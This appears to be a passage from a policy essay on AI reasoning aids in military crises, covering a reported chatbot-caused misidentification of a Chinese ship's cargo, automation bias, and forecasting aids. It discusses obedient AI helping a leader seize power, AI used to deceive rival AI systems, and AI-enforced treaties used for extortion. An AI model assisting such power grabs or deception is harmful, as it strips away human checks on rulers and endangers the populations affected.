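An analyst at a special operations command had written the report with the help of a chatbot, which misidentified the cargo. One source said the report "almost started a war". According to the extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), armed troops were preparing to board the ship and military planes were in the air when officials looked more closely at the report and found the mistake, just before the operation.

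CNN relied on four anonymous sources. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that CNN did not specify what the ship was actually carrying, and that US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment. If the account is right, the planned boarding depended on the false belief, because officials called it off once they learned the truth. Whether a boarding would have led to war is much less clear. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors eventually searched it in Saudi Arabia and found none. The accusation infuriated China but did not lead to fighting.

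The *Yinhe* affair also shows that intelligence agencies can make this kind of mistake without AI. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford wargaming researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, makes a similar point in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026). She says bad intelligence officers have always failed to question their sources. AI makes it easier for them to feel confident and harder to see where the information came from.

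Keating considers the incident a textbook case of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much and to miss problems it has not flagged. His reading is plausible, though he acknowledges that outsiders do not know exactly how the analyst used the chatbot. He also cites a report in *+972 Magazine* that Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for an AI system that picked bombing targets in Gaza, despite evidence that it was wrong up to 10 percent of the time.

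Researchers found automation bias in experiments long before chatbots existed. In the 1990s Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit. Students with a reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than those without one. They missed events that the aid did not flag, and they followed its wrong advice even when instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted it.

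A more accurate source can result in more uncaught errors if superiors trust it too much. Suppose human analysts get 10 percent of their reports wrong and their superiors catch 90 percent of those errors, leaving 1 percent of all reports wrong and uncaught. If only 4 percent of AI-assisted reports are wrong, but superiors trust them and catch just half of the errors, 2 percent are wrong and uncaught.

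Excessive trust in AI may be temporary. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, suggests that people trust a new technology too much at first, when they expect it to work like magic. After it disappoints them, they may trust it too little, even once it has become reliable. In an earlier experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, and that those with a little knowledge relied on it too much. This overreliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A leader who has used a chatbot for a few months may be among those most likely to rely on it too much.

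AI reasoning aids could also do harm when they are accurate. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that AI may speed up escalation and overwhelm decision-makers with information during a crisis. If leaders come to depend on these systems, enemies will also try to deceive the systems. AI Frontiers reports that recent Chinese wargames have prepared for battles in which each side's AI tries to distort what the other side's AI perceives.

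### Three uses of obedient AI

How much a reasoning aid could help depends on what the leader is about to do. The table gives guesses for three cases, not counting any harm the aids might cause. The guesses are meant only to show how much the same argument's results can differ from case to case.

| What the leader might do | Error is decisive | Aid can correct it | Leader heeds it | Share averted |
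|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI to strike a rival's AI programme for fear of its lead | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 6% |
| Use AI to retaliate after misreading an incident | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 29% |
| Use AI to seize power | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1% |

If a state expects its rival to develop AI that could overpower everyone else, it may attack the rival's AI programme while it still can. The rival might promise not to abuse its lead, but nobody could hold it to that promise afterwards. This commitment problem could lead to war even between leaders who see the situation accurately.

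An aid could still help if the fear is exaggerated or the attack would not work. Suppose a government would lose 100 if its rival gained a decisive lead and used it, and 40 in the war that a strike would start. If the strike would certainly stop the rival, striking is worthwhile when the chance of the larger loss is above 40 percent. If the strike would only halve that chance, the threshold rises to 80 percent. A government that puts the chance at 60 percent would therefore attack if it believed the strike was certain to work, but not if an aid convinced it that the rival would probably recover.

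But an accurate forecast could also start this war. Suppose a complacent government puts the chance at 30 percent and the aid correctly raises that estimate to 60. If the government could really stop its rival, it now has a reason to attack.

Forecasts of this kind are especially hard. Satellites can find a data centre but cannot show which models it is running. AI Frontiers points out that analysts can count ships and missiles and compare what they do, whereas nobody knows how a model's test scores translate into performance in battle. It cites the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the 1950s, when Americans wrongly believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. It also says that policymakers are treating second place in AI as total defeat. If that belief is wrong, an aid may be most valuable here for correcting it.

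The AI's obedience is part of the difficulty, because a rival has to worry about the intentions of whoever controls the system, now and after the next election or coup. An AI that would refuse to help subjugate other countries would reassure them more, but only if they could verify that it would refuse and its owner could not retrain it to comply.

**Retaliation after a misread incident.** A reasoning aid should be most useful when neither side wants a war and something goes wrong, such as a collision at sea or a false missile warning. The leader has a false belief, would want to correct it, and may have overlooked an obvious alternative. In Payne's games, models treated accidents as aggression. A simple program that listed other explanations and prompted for evidence to distinguish them might have helped.

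Horowitz thinks AI could also recognize a missile launch sooner, giving leaders more time to think before they had to respond and making them less likely to act on their first impression. He adds that militaries have strong reasons to test AI carefully and to train operators not to trust it blindly, because they want their weapons to work and to stay under their control. He admits that there is almost no evidence yet, because militaries have barely begun to use modern AI in nuclear systems.

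Other uses of AI may take away the extra time. According to AI Frontiers, leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming strike and decide how to respond. Manoeuvring hypersonic weapons, which rely on AI-enabled guidance, could cut this to under ten minutes. An aid can also cause the false alarm, as it did with the Chinese ship. Horowitz worries that a future officer in Stanislav Petrov's position might trust the machine.

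Incidents like these have rarely led to war, even without reasoning aids. The aids might therefore prevent a large share of a small number of wars, although one of those wars could be nuclear.

A president could use obedient AI to cancel elections and seize power without being mistaken about anything. The president would gain while others bore the harm, and bargaining theory implies that an adviser can do least in such cases. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse. If AI can do their work, it removes that restraint. *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (DiNapoli 2026) discusses how an AI model built around the Oval Office could affect the constitutional limits on executive power. It responds to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who has identified five mechanisms by which AI will concentrate power in the presidency.

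Some coup plotters misjudge their chances. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempted coups between 1950 and 2010, about half of which failed. A good forecast might have deterred many of the plotters who failed, but it might also have encouraged others who wrongly thought they would fail.

Better judgment about the odds of a coup can reduce or increase the number that succeed, depending on how much risk the plotters will accept. Suppose twenty people are each considering a coup. Ten have a 30 percent chance of success and ten have a 70 percent chance, but nobody knows which group they are in, so each estimates 50 percent. If they will act on any chance above 40 percent, all twenty try and about ten succeed. With accurate forecasts, only the ten with good odds try, and about seven succeed. If they will act only on a chance above 60 percent, nobody tries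 without the forecasts, but with them the ten with good odds try and about seven succeed.

The same applies to aggressors abroad, as the earlier discussion of Hitler suggested. Forethought recognizes part of this danger, warning that some coordination tools could help small cliques take and keep power. Aids would do more good against a would-be dictator if they were used by judges, legislators, journalists and junior officers, who need to notice what is happening and know that others have noticed too.

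### A forecaster that both sides trust

A reasoning aid used by only one government may widen the disagreement that leads to war, so rivals might do better to share one. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that an AI with a strong track record could align the parties' expectations.

In the earlier example of mutual optimism, A put its chance of winning at 0.75 and B put A's chance at 0.45, so they could not agree on a deal. If both accepted a forecaster's estimate of 0.60, they could settle. Correcting either leader alone would also have helped here, but a shared forecast does not require guessing which of them is wrong.

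An AI forecaster can help resolve a disagreement between two states only if the disagreement comes from bias or from different readings of the same facts. If one state is confident because it has a secret weapon, it would be right to ignore a forecast that doesn't account for the weapon. The state could disclose the weapon to the forecaster, but it would also have an incentive to claim a weapon it didn't have, so the forecaster would need a way to verify the claim.

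Forethought proposes systems that could process both sides' secrets in confidence, and AI arms inspectors that governments could trust not to leak. An inspector could look at everything and report only a fair settlement. This would improve on human inspectors, whom Saddam Hussein had reason to suspect of working with American intelligence. But even the recommendation would reveal some information about each side's strength. If the inspector recommends giving state A 70 percent of what is in dispute, state B learns that A is strong and can start looking for the reason.

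If state A were weak, it would prefer to keep the inspector out, but it might agree because refusing would look like an admission of weakness. A strong A might also refuse if its strength depended on surprise, as Japan's partly did in 1904, so B would learn little from a refusal. Both sides would also have to trust the software. Washington and Beijing would each worry about an inspector made by the other, and each would suspect the other of staging what the inspector saw.

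Verification can help with commitment problems caused by undetected arming, as in Debs and Monteiro's model. For AI programmes, inspectors would probably have to examine the computers and the software on them, because they could learn little from the buildings. They might find that the rival is further ahead than anyone had feared.

Monitoring cannot help when everyone can already see the shift in power. In the earlier example of a ten-year prize, both sides knew from the start that B would break the agreement once it was strong enough. An AI could prevent the war only by enforcing the agreement, which would require control over something B could not do without. Forethought thinks that robust enough systems might one day enforce parts of a treaty. It also warns that tools for making binding promises can be used to make binding threats, and that states might race to use them for extortion.

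Rivals would be unlikely to give that much control to a system that was new to them. They could first test its forecasts on matters where neither has much to hide, such as the course of other countries' wars. That would take years, and the shift in power they are worried about may happen sooner.
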